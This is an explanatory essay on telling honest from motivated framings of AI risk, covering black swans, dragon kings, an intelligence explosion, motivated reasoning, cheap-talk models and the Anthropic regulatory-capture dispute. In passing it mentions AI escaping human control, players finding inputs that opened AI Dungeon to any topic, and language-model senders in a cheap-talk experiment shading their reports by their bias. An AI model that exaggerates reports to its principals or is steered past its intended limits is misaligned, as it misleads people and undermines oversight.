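# Telling honest framings of AI risk from motivated ones: tests of good faith in claims about predictability

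## What it means to frame AI risk as predictable or surprising, and to do so in good faith

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause harm on a very large scale, for example by helping attackers build biological weapons or by escaping human control. Executives, researchers, campaigners and officials disagree over how likely such harm is and what kind of event it would be. Some present it as the continuation of a trend that researchers have already measured, some as an outlier that gives warning signs, and some as a surprise that nobody can forecast.

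Framing AI risk means choosing to present it as predictable or as surprising, which a speaker can do without saying anything false. The choice still affects policy. A government that expects danger on a known schedule can time its legislation to match, while one that expects danger without warning has to spend its effort on resilience, or may decide that it can do nothing useful yet. Each of these responses benefits someone, so a listener has reason to ask whether the speaker holds the framing in good faith, meaning that the speaker believes it and would keep it if it stopped serving their interests. People disagree about whether outsiders should judge motives at all.

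### Three framings

The trend framing is the claim that people can foresee dangerous AI outcomes by extending measured trends. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is an example. Its scenario *AI 2027*, about the effects of superhuman AI, drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and its writers' earlier forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's original forecasting model relied on measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a coding task (in human working time) an AI system can complete. The group used these measurements to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date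 for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group had published the model. So someone can accept the trend framing and still be quite unsure of the date. People who accept it tend to want laws and safeguards in force before the trend reaches a dangerous level.

The black swan framing is the claim that nobody could expect the decisive event from past experience. The term comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who in *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, gives such an event three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and people afterwards concoct explanations that make it look predictable. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the safety of their systems, describes an AI version, in which a rare combination of inputs makes a system go haywire or adopt an unsafe goal.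 Developers cannot rule this out by testing, because a system in use receives far more inputs than testers could try. *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) goes further and treats catastrophic failures in complex AI systems as inevitable. The natural policy response is robustness, for instance enough redundancy that other systems keep a failing one in check. But the framing also suits people who want no rules, since a legislature can hardly regulate a harm that nobody can describe.

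In the dragon king framing, an extreme event has its own mechanism and may give warning signs, even though ordinary statistics would not predict it. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, starts from the power law, a statistical pattern in which very large events are rare but lie on the same curve as small ones. If earthquakes follow this pattern at every size, a great earthquake is just a small one that did not stop, and nothing distinguishes it beforehand. In several systems, though, Sornette finds that the largest event lies far off the curve. Paris is several times bigger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest, and the final rupture of a loaded material releases many times more energy than any earlier crack. He attributes these outliers to positive feedback, which amplifies some events and not others. This separate mechanism can produce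 warning signs, as in the carbon-composite pressure tanks of rockets, where acoustic emissions accelerate before the tank fails.

Sornette meant the idea as a reply to Taleb, and *Prediction* (2010) calls it a "frontal refutal" of the black swan view. His method aims only to predict the end of a financial bubble, which may come as a crash, a plateau or a slow decay. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) reports advance warnings of the 2006 peak in American real estate and of major corrections in Chinese stock markets, though this is his own group's account.

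The nearest AI counterpart is the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and years of progress happen within months. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which better systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems. They regard the result as a qualitative shift from the fast but mostly steady progress of recent years, with an onset that outsiders might detect. This pattern fits Sornette's label well, though their argument doesn't depend on it. To make such a shift more visible, they want governments to consider requiring companies to report measures such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce.

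Such signs may give little warning. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models the loop as improvements that arrive at random, at a rate that rises with capability. Even with every parameter known, the margin of error in a forecast of the time left before the explosion stays the same fraction of the expected wait as the explosion approaches. The paper also gives a formula for how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell an accelerating flow from a constant one. With improvements of 10% each and the paper's illustrative growth exponent of 0.39, the formula gives about 29 at a 5% error level. By then, roughly two-thirds of the expected time to the explosion has passed. These are properties of a model, which Li and colleagues do not offer as a forecast. Real observers are in a worse position than the ideal one because researchers have no agreed measure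 of the automation of AI research, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out.

### Why one set of facts allows several honest framings

The evidence does not single out one framing of AI risk, so a person can call it predictable or surprising without being mistaken or dishonest. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using language models. A model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular abilities can improve abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. The paper compares this with weather,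 where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

The same may be true of a dangerous skill as of addition. Total capability can follow a curve while a particular harm does not, so one speaker can tell a parliament that AI progress is predictable, another can say that AI harms arrive as surprises, and both can cite the same paper correctly. A single author can also use both framings without contradiction. Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop and also cite tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project has dated the explosion itself to 2027, according to the title of a November 2026 update listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

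The choice of what to count also matters. In Sornette's example, a market falls 10% on each of three successive days. A one-day fall of that size has a probability of about one in a thousand, so three independent falls in a row have a probability of one in a billion and would be expected about once in 4 million years. Yet crashes of that size have happened repeatedly within living memory. They look like freak events to someone counting daily returns, but counting whole runs of losses reveals a distinct class of event, in which losses feed on one another. The finer analysis does not always favour the dragon king, however. Some seismologists report an excess of very large earthquakes along particular faults, while others reply that the excess vanishes when the data are not divided by fault.

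Surprise also depends on the observer. Taleb argues that there is no "objective" black swan: the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, add that such events can occur even in a world that has not changed, because people misjudge how likely or how harmful something is. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data on AI research automation exists only inside the companies doing it. An executive who had seen that data may therefore be dishonest in saying "Nobody could have seen this coming", even if a member of the public could say it honestly.

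### Lying, indifference, motivated reasoning and error

Suppose the executive says, "No one can predict what these systems will do next," and the statement misleads her audience. At least four different things could have happened, and people who accuse each other of bad faith often fail to distinguish them.

She may be lying, in which case she believes the company's internal forecasts and denies that anyone could make them. Or she may not care whether what she says is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this "bullshit". He distinguished it from lying because a liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to think he knows the truth in order to avoid it (passage reproduced in Batista, 2020, *On Bullshit*). *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) describes the attitude as indifference toward truth and falsity. An executive of this kind says that AI is unpredictable because audiences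 like hearing it, and the claim may be true, but she would make it either way.

In motivated reasoning, by contrast, the speaker is sincere but forms or keeps a belief because she wants it to be true. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want a conclusion search their memory for facts and rules that would support it, and draw it only if they can build a case that might persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that their search was lopsided, or that with another goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. If asked whether she believes what she said, our executive would truthfully answer yes.

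The remaining possibility is honest error. She misread the evidence, but she either had no stake in the answer or did not let that stake influence her.

By the definition above, an honest mistake is made in good faith. Lies and bullshit are not, because the speaker does not believe the claim. Motivated reasoning meets half the definition, because the speaker believes the claim but would probably not keep believing it if their incentives changed. The broader term "motivated rhetoric" covers any framing that a speaker uses because it serves them, whether or not they believe it. This term is useful because an outsider can rarely tell whether the speaker is sincere.

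Even in the laboratory, psychologists have had trouble telling motivated reasoning from honest reasoning. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the research on motivated reasoning without appealing to motives. They argued that people may have drawn self-serving conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Similarly, a skeptic whose career rests on AI being overhyped may have chosen that career because she already believed AI was overhyped.

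Framings make the problem worse because they are harder to check than factual claims. An outsider can test the claim that a model gets 80% of three-digit additions right by giving it additions to do. The same kind of test isn't possible for "AI risk is fundamentally a matter of surprise", which is largely a recommendation about which facts to attend to. Even the outcome may not settle it, because people find explanations after a disaster that make it look foreseeable, which is the third attribute of Taleb's black swans. Kunda argues that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, so motivated reasoning should be easiest where several justifications are respectable, as they are for the three framings.

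Good faith is also different from accuracy. A lobbyist who would say anything for a fee may still be right. A scrupulous forecaster may be wrong, since even trying harder to be accurate does not guarantee accuracy. Kunda cites an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which people who expected to justify their judgments gave more weight to irrelevant information than others did. Showing that a speaker is motivated therefore does not refute the framing, but it does give listeners a reason to put less weight on the speaker's word when nobody can check the evidence directly.

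### How much a test can prove

Because motives are hidden, any test of good faith has to work from conduct, and its force depends on how differently honest and motivated speakers behave. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of a piece of conduct from an honest speaker divided by its probability from a motivated one. Bayes' rule then says how far to revise an opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

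Here "honest" has to include honest error, and "motivated" lumps together the liar, the bullshitter and the motivated reasoner.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of honest speakers and 50% of motivated speakers pass some test, and that the listener's prior odds that a speaker is honest are 1 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, for a pass and 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, for a failure. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

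| What the listener observes | Odds of honesty | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One pass | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| One failure | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| Two passes, independent tests | 2.56 to 1 | 72% |
| Two passes, tests that always agree | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

The test is fairly good, but its result changes a listener's estimate only modestly, and the starting estimate matters a great deal. A listener who starts at a 20% chance that the speaker is honest would reach 29% after she passes, the same estimate a neutral listener reaches after she fails. Two listeners can therefore see her pass the same test, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether she is honest.

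The last two rows of the table differ in whether they assume the tests are independent. Multiplying 1.6 by 1.6 is valid only if, among honest speakers and separately among motivated ones, passing the first test makes passing the second no more likely. That is often doubtful, because a capable communications department could get an insincere speaker through several tests at once. The correct ratio for a second test compares only speakers who have already passed the first. If 90% of the honest speakers in that group and 80% of the motivated ones pass the second test, the ratio is 1.125, and the probability of honesty rises only from 62% to 64%.

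Similarly, a speaker's announcement that they follow the evidence wherever it leads is weak evidence of good faith, because anyone can make it. Economists call such a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it at the time. If 98% of honest speakers and 95% of motivated ones make the announcement, its ratio is about 1.03, and hearing it raises a neutral listener's confidence that the speaker is honest from 50% to 51%. A refusal would carry more information, because 2% of honest speakers and 5% of motivated ones would refuse, which is again a ratio of 0.4. But refusals would be so rare that any estimate of that ratio would be based on a handful of speakers, some of whom may simply dislike making announcements.

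## Three views on judging a speaker's motives

A speaker's assurances of good faith carry little weight, so listeners often look at what the speaker stands to gain. Some people think this is ordinary prudence. Others think only the argument matters and that talk of motives distracts from it. A third group would test how speakers behave, because nobody can observe a motive directly.

### Treating interests as evidence

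In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) asks who gains from warnings about AI. He borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "bootleggers", two groups who wanted the United States to ban alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists believed that drink was ruining society, while bootleggers made money selling it illegally. He says the Baptists of AI sincerely believe that it threatens human existence ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). He describes the bootleggers as chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from startups and open-source competitors. He adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

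The argument holds even if the people giving the warnings are sincere. Andreessen thinks bootleggers usually win because sincere reformers give them cover. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks are now much larger. If he is right, a listener who knows that a campaigner is sincere still doesn't know whom the campaign serves.

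Andreessen says he would not normally question motives. He makes an exception for the claim that AI will kill everyone because he considers it untestable, and because he thinks some people who believe it are already calling for violence. The first reason is better, because when nobody can check a claim directly, a speaker's reasons for making it are among the few things left to examine.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in a post that 404 Media quoted. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve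 the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

The remark that provoked Sacks framed AI as unpredictable. On a podcast that May, in remarks quoted by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, he had called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about". But he complained that people were exaggerating these worries beyond the evidence, and he suspected they had an agenda.

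The history of tobacco shows why such suspicion can be reasonable. From the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s, tobacco companies heavily funded research and advocacy that disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer and the harms of passive smoking (Miller, *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, summarising Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, 2010). A smoker in 1960 who knew no epidemiology could have reached the right conclusion by asking who was paying for the reassuring studies. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) gives another example, the petroleum industry's efforts to cast doubt on climate change.

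### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Economists have a formal version of this argument. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies a sender who knows something a receiver needs to know, when the two want different decisions. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest case, which is easy to apply to a dispute over AI.

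Suppose a company knows how dangerous its next model is. The danger is a number ω between 0 and 1, and beforehand every value is equally likely. A government chooses how strict its rules will be, a number a, and wants a to equal ω. The company would profit from somewhat stricter rules, so it wants a to equal ω + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal:

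government's loss = (a − ω)²

company's loss = (a − ω − b)²

The company's message is cheap talk, and the government knows the size of the bias.

If b is 0.1, the company cannot credibly report the exact danger. If the government believed exact reports, a company with a danger of 0.5 would have a reason to report 0.6. If the government learned to subtract 0.1, the company would have a reason to report 0.7, and so on. A vaguer message can still be credible, because a company that wants only slightly stricter rules may get far stricter rules than it wants if it exaggerates.

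Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below some dividing point t, and "high" otherwise. The government responds to each message with the middle of the corresponding range, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". For the company to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the messages when the danger is exactly t. Its ideal, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

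t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + ¼

t = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3. The government sets its rules at 0.15 when it hears "low" and 0.65 when it hears "high", and a company with a danger of 0.3 wants 0.4, halfway between the two. N distinguishable messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the bias. Three messages therefore require a bias below one-twelfth, or about 0.083, so a bias of 0.1 allows only two. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven. At a bias of 0.25 the dividing point falls to zero, and at that bias or above the government learns nothing from what the company says.

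The result supports discounting what interested speakers say, but not ignoring it altogether. Even with a bias of 0.1, hearing "low" or "high" from the company cuts the government's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 to 0.031.

"Low" is also the more precise message, because it narrows the danger to between 0 and 0.3, while "high" leaves anything from 0.3 to 1. So when a company gains from alarm, its reassurances are fairly precise, but its alarms give little information about how bad things are. If a company instead favors laxer rules by the same amount, the dividing point moves to 0.7, and its admissions of danger become the more precise messages.

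Real speakers may be more informative than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that people in laboratory versions of the game often reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. In their experiment, most language models playing the sender stated the true number plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing.

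### When every speaker has an interest

In the model, the government knows the size and direction of the company's bias, but observers of the AI debate disagree about both. Warnings might win Anthropic protective rules and free publicity, though strict rules would also cost it money, and Clark's post drew an attack from the White House. Someone who assumes that Anthropic gains from alarm will attribute its warnings to greed, and if it had stayed silent, someone who assumes that it gains from lax rules could have attributed the silence to greed as well. Since greed could explain either choice, attributing the choice to greed gives no reason to revise an opinion of the speaker.

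The accusation also applies to Sacks and Andreessen, who made it. Gizmodo replied to Sacks by pointing out that he was a venture capitalist who had made much of his fortune investing in technology companies. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in AI startups, which he says regulation would harm, so by his own standard readers should discount his essay too.

Anthropic's defenders disputed the facts. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rebutted the charge and that the investor Reid Hoffman took the company's side. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Anthropic has also pointed to exemptions for smaller developers in legislation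 it has supported. That last answer is the most useful, because outsiders can check whether the legislation spares the startups that Anthropic is accused of trying to crush.

Payment is also a poor guide to what someone will say. Andreessen wrote in his essay that universities pay people to attack AI, and he linked to an example. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs reported that the link led to a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

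### Judging only the argument

Andreessen concedes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". Rejecting or accepting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, so it is equally a mistake to think that a campaigner must be right because she has nothing to gain.

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, who work in a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University and disagree with one another about AI, try to avoid this mistake in a 2026 essay. They suspect motivated reasoning on both sides. They think executives have come to believe their own hype, while academics and artists, whose livelihoods AI threatens, have lowered their standards for arguments against it. But they say that this doesn't refute anyone, and they go on to examine the arguments, including the claim that chatbots are an environmental disaster. They estimate that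 a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year. If those figures are right, giving up chatbots does little for the climate, whatever the motives of the person urging it. They are more concerned about how fast the industry's energy use will grow.

Philosophers of science have argued about motives in debates over scientific dissent. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann asked whether anyone could reliably identify "normatively inappropriate dissent", meaning dissent without any of the benefits that even mistaken dissent can have, such as exposing weak points in an accepted theory. They concluded that every proposed method would also exclude valuable disagreement.

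In her review of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's book, *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman explains that a rule against financial motives would exclude the tobacco industry's scientists, but also Paul Offit, a prominent supporter of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change with investments in alternative energy. A rule against bad faith would require judging which of scientists' many psychological reasons for doing research count as bad faith, which de Melo-Martín and Intemann think is hard.

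Biddle and Leuschner had tried to identify harmful dissent by its risks and standards. Miller sets out their four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if all of these hold:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
- The research guards against risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
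- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The tobacco industry's campaign meets all four conditions. But people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who dispute the safety of childhood vaccines, are working against the drug companies' interests, so they don't meet the third. Biddle and Leuschner never claimed that their sufficient conditions cover every case, but missing such clear ones makes their account less useful. Another critique, *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016), argues that outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to do harm, and that what matters is whether someone produces skewed science and spreads it effectively.

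Miller replaces the conditions with three of his own, and any one is enough to condemn a dissent. The process behind the dissent may be politically illegitimate, for example because of massive lobbying. The dissent may distribute the risks of error unjustly. Or it may set its standards of evidence outside a workable range. Scientists who normally accept a 5% chance of a false positive could reasonably accept 7% when the stakes call for it, but at 45% they could hardly tell a real effect from chance.

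All of these criteria are hard to apply to catastrophic AI risk. They presuppose a scientific consensus from which someone dissents, but researchers disagree too widely about AI risk for any side to claim a consensus. There is also no conventional standard of evidence for forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Biddle and Leuschner's fourth condition may fit job losses, which would fall mostly on people outside the companies, but an AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers.

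Above all, the parties disagree about which mistake would be worse. Miller discusses a similar problem with AIDS, where some deniers thought the treatments caused the symptoms, so each side believed the other was exposing patients to an unfair risk. In the AI debate, Andreessen fears that precaution could lead to large-scale violence, while the people he criticises fear that neglecting it could lead to human extinction. When predictions of harm conflict, Miller would go with whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That requires someone to assess the evidence, which is what people who favour judging only the argument want.

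### Sincere but wrong

Some critics of the AI industry now accept that people who warn about AI's dangers are sincere. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the probability that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, responded that such warnings were more than marketing and that the people giving them meant what they said. But Karpf (2026) writes in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them".

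An article in Prospect on the same episode argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, so successfully that the industry now seems to believe it. The writer thinks the real dispute is over this framing, not anyone's probability estimates, and complains that journalists rarely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

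Granting that the people Sacks accused are sincere undercuts his accusation, but it doesn't concede that they are right about AI. If Karpf is right, even a perfect test of honesty would not help the public judge whether AI is dangerous. Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends the developers' sincerity, could be right about their motives even if they are wrong about the risk.

Besides examining the argument, Karpf calls the Rationalists ideologues and compares them to Scientologists. He says practically everyone in AI safety belongs to this online community. He also thinks the heads of the AI companies will say whatever serves their immediate interests. These claims are about where beliefs come from, so using them to refute the argument would commit the genetic fallacy.

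The habits of a researcher's community are a better reason to discount her testimony than to reject her argument. When she lays out premises that anyone can check, those habits have no bearing on whether the conclusion follows. When she says that people inside the laboratories are frightened, she is asking the public to treat their fear as evidence. Fear is good evidence only if the researchers would have been less afraid had the danger been smaller. If their community would have frightened them anyway, as Karpf believes, their fear is weak evidence about AI. But his readers would need some evidence for that, such as a record of how the same people responded when evidence contradicted their views. The researchers may also have seen data that the public has not, in which case dismissing their testimony would discard information that outsiders cannot yet get any other way.

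### Testing conduct

People who prefer to test behaviour think they can do better here. The title of the essay *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* states part of their idea. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. If bad intent is a disposition, a speaker can feel sincere and still have it, and other people can look for it in what she does. This view is useful for thinking about motivated reasoners, who would pass Andreessen's polygraph.

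Miller recounts a 2001 case in which a researcher employed by industry fed ladybugs corn genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworms. After eight days almost all the ladybugs were dead. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe. Knowing who employed the researcher would make a reader suspicious, but comparing the lengths of the two experiments gives much stronger grounds for suspicion and doesn't require guessing at anyone's feelings. This test is also fair to both sides, because an environmental group that stopped a study just before an unwelcome result would fail it too.

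Sobel and Crawford's model gives another reason to look at conduct. The company in that model can convey so little because its messages are free and nobody can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with models in which information is verifiable, so speakers can withhold it but cannot lie. Claims about AI risk can move from the first category towards the second. A vague warning is cheap talk, but a forecast with a date can be checked when the date arrives, and internal documents can reveal that a company believed something other than what it was telling the public, as Exxon's did on climate change.

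Even people who start with a speaker's interests tend to end up examining the speaker's conduct. In 2019, Oreskes suggested that dissent is inappropriate when scientists act in bad faith and stand to lose money if the consensus prevails. Yet she accepts that industry-funded science can be valuable as long as scientists disclose their conflicts of interest and submit to critical scrutiny. Miller points out that her test then depends on whether the dissenters follow the norms of scrutiny. Andreessen, too, tells readers to "watch their actions, not their words" when AI developers warn about their own products.

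Judging motives by conduct is difficult because someone has to interpret the conduct. The philosopher Helen Longino proposed that dissent is inappropriate when dissenters persist while ignoring criticism. Miller asks who should decide whether they have ignored it, and when everyone else may stop answering them. De Melo-Martín and Intemann raise a similar worry about scientific standards, since the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has violated them. A speaker who gives a legislature and a group of investors different accounts of AI risk may be deceiving one of them or answering different questions.

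Publishing a test also shows insincere speakers how to pass it. A speaker who passes every test may be sincere but wrong, so Karpf's objection still applies.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether laypeople can judge the arguments unaided. If they can, they have little need to consider motives. Furman doubts it, at least within science. Economists who measure consumer prices must decide how much weight to give different households, for instance, and a reader needs a good grasp of economics even to notice that this is a value judgment. The writer in Prospect likewise thinks that public debate has few resources for criticising what technologists say. But anyone can compare 11 kg with 14 tonnes. Furman also points out that values are easier to see in discussions of policy. A voter may be unable to tell whether a trend in AI capabilities will continue, but she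 can still decide how large a risk of catastrophe would justify delaying a profitable technology. The honesty of her sources matters most for the forecast, because that is where she needs help.

People also disagree about whether conduct separates honest speakers from motivated ones. Karpf predicts that the leading AI companies will abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient. But he also says that each of their leaders has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company building superintelligent AI first. A leader who believed this might break a promise to slow down because he sincerely thought keeping it would be dangerous, while a cynical leader might break the same promise for money. A broken promise would then be about equally likely from either leader, so it would be very weak evidence of his motives.

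The last disagreement is about the harm that accusations do. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that being able to assume good intentions in a conversation is a public good, which people damage whenever they attack one another's intentions. He accepts that the damage is sometimes worth it. Misplaced suspicion can also do serious harm. Former South African president Thabo Mbeki suspected mainstream AIDS scientists of at least implicit racism, so he turned to dissenters instead. Furman, following de Melo-Martín and Intemann, attributes 330,000 avoidable deaths to this.

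Too much trust also does harm, as fifty years of tobacco research showed. Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* argues, against de Melo-Martín and Intemann, that leaving problematic dissent alone can be dangerous and that singling it out is sometimes the best option.

An accuser would be wrong more often with a worse test. In the earlier worked example, someone who accused every speaker who failed of dishonesty would be wrong 29% of the time. A more careful observer could report what a speaker did without judging their motives. A company that has told a legislature one thing and its investors another can explain the difference or correct the record, but it has no comparable way to answer a charge about what it secretly believes.

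## Whether the message changes between audiences and issues

A speaker who believes a framing should keep to it with every audience. AI company executives talk to investors, legislators, customers and their own staff, and each group would like to hear something different about how predictable AI is. Comparing what the executives tell each group is one way to test their good faith, but a careless comparison will make almost anyone look insincere, since everybody adapts to an audience.

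### Matching the statements

The comparison starts with collecting statements that one speaker made to different audiences. For a company, these might come from testimony, calls with investors, a share prospectus, blog posts and, if they ever become public, internal memos. Whoever collects them should choose a rule for what to include before reading, such as every remark about forecasting in two given years. Otherwise a critic can search ten years of speeches for the two statements that conflict most. The speaker has to be the same because an engineer's gloomy post and a chief executive's cheerful interview may only show that two people disagree.

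Two statements are comparable if they match on quantity, date and confidence. "Capability" could mean a benchmark score, revenue or the power to help someone build a weapon, and these need not rise together. The dates matter because a person who called AI unpredictable in 2022 and predictable in 2026 may have learned something in between. Confidence matters because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% can consistently say both "we expect this model to be safe" and "we can't rule out a disaster".

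Any differences can then be sorted:

- **Emphasis:** the speaker dwells on different truths, such as a model's benefits at a product launch and its dangers at a hearing.
- **Scope:** the statements cover different things, such as average performance and one particular skill, though listeners may not notice.
- **Contradiction:** the statements cannot both be true, and nothing the speaker learned in between explains the change.

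Only an unexplained contradiction is strong evidence about whether a speaker is honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that a search would find one in 3% of honest speakers and 20% of motivated ones. Finding one has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, which lowers a neutral listener's confidence in the speaker's honesty from 50% to 13%. Finding none has a ratio of about 1.2 and raises that confidence only to 55%. A change of emphasis is almost no evidence either way. If 90% of honest speakers and 95% of motivated ones change their emphasis, seeing a change lowers the listener's confidence from 50% to 49%.

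### A pair that looks like a contradiction

A chief executive might tell investors that AI capability rises predictably with the computing power used in training, then tell legislators that nobody can foresee the harms. This looks suspicious because the first claim could help her raise money and the second could help her avoid being held responsible.

Yet Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made both claims in one 2022 paper. They argued that the smooth curves relating a model's loss to its size, data and compute "de-risk investments" in large models, because a developer can calculate the cost of a given result and compare it with its value. They also warned that harmful abilities might appear abruptly in large models, as three-digit addition had in GPT-3. Other abilities go unnoticed until someone prompts the model for them. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found inputs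 that made it discuss any topic, so a product designed for one purpose gave access to everything the model could do.

The executive's two statements therefore differ in scope, since one is about overall performance and the other about particular harms. Ganguli and colleagues also wrote for policymakers and funders at once, so each group could read what the other was told. An executive who makes only the first statement to investors and only the second to legislators gives both an incomplete picture. Both could fairly complain of this, though it is a lesser fault. She would also need to show that a claim from 2022 still holds for current models.

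The statements would contradict each other if they were worded differently. Suppose she tells investors, "Our curves show us before training what the next model will be able to do," and in the same month tells legislators, "Nobody can know before training what the next model will be able to do." These two claims match in quantity, date and confidence, so they cannot both be true.

Many real cases would fall between these two. She might tell investors that by 2028 customers will have replaced half their programmers with her company's product, and tell legislators that nobody can estimate the effect on programmers' jobs. Her sales forecast implies a rough estimate of job losses at those customers, though it isn't itself a forecast of employment. Critics who call this a contradiction should state the assumption that connects the two claims, for example that the customers will not hire the programmers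 back for other work, so that she can dispute it.

### The ExxonMobil documents

The best-documented use of such a comparison comes from the oil industry. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of editorials. They recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and human-caused. Among documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones (16 of 20) and 83% of the peer-reviewed ones acknowledged it, compared with 12% of the advertorials (3 of 26). Of the advertorials, 81% expressed doubt. The internal and advertorial samples are small.

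The internal documents and the advertorials only partly overlap in time. The internal documents run from 1977 to 1995, and all but two predate the 1990 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), while the advertorials run from 1989 to 2004. Scientists became much more certain in between. Supran and Oreskes therefore treated doubt that warming was real as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were causing it as reasonable until 1995, the years when the IPCC reached those conclusions.

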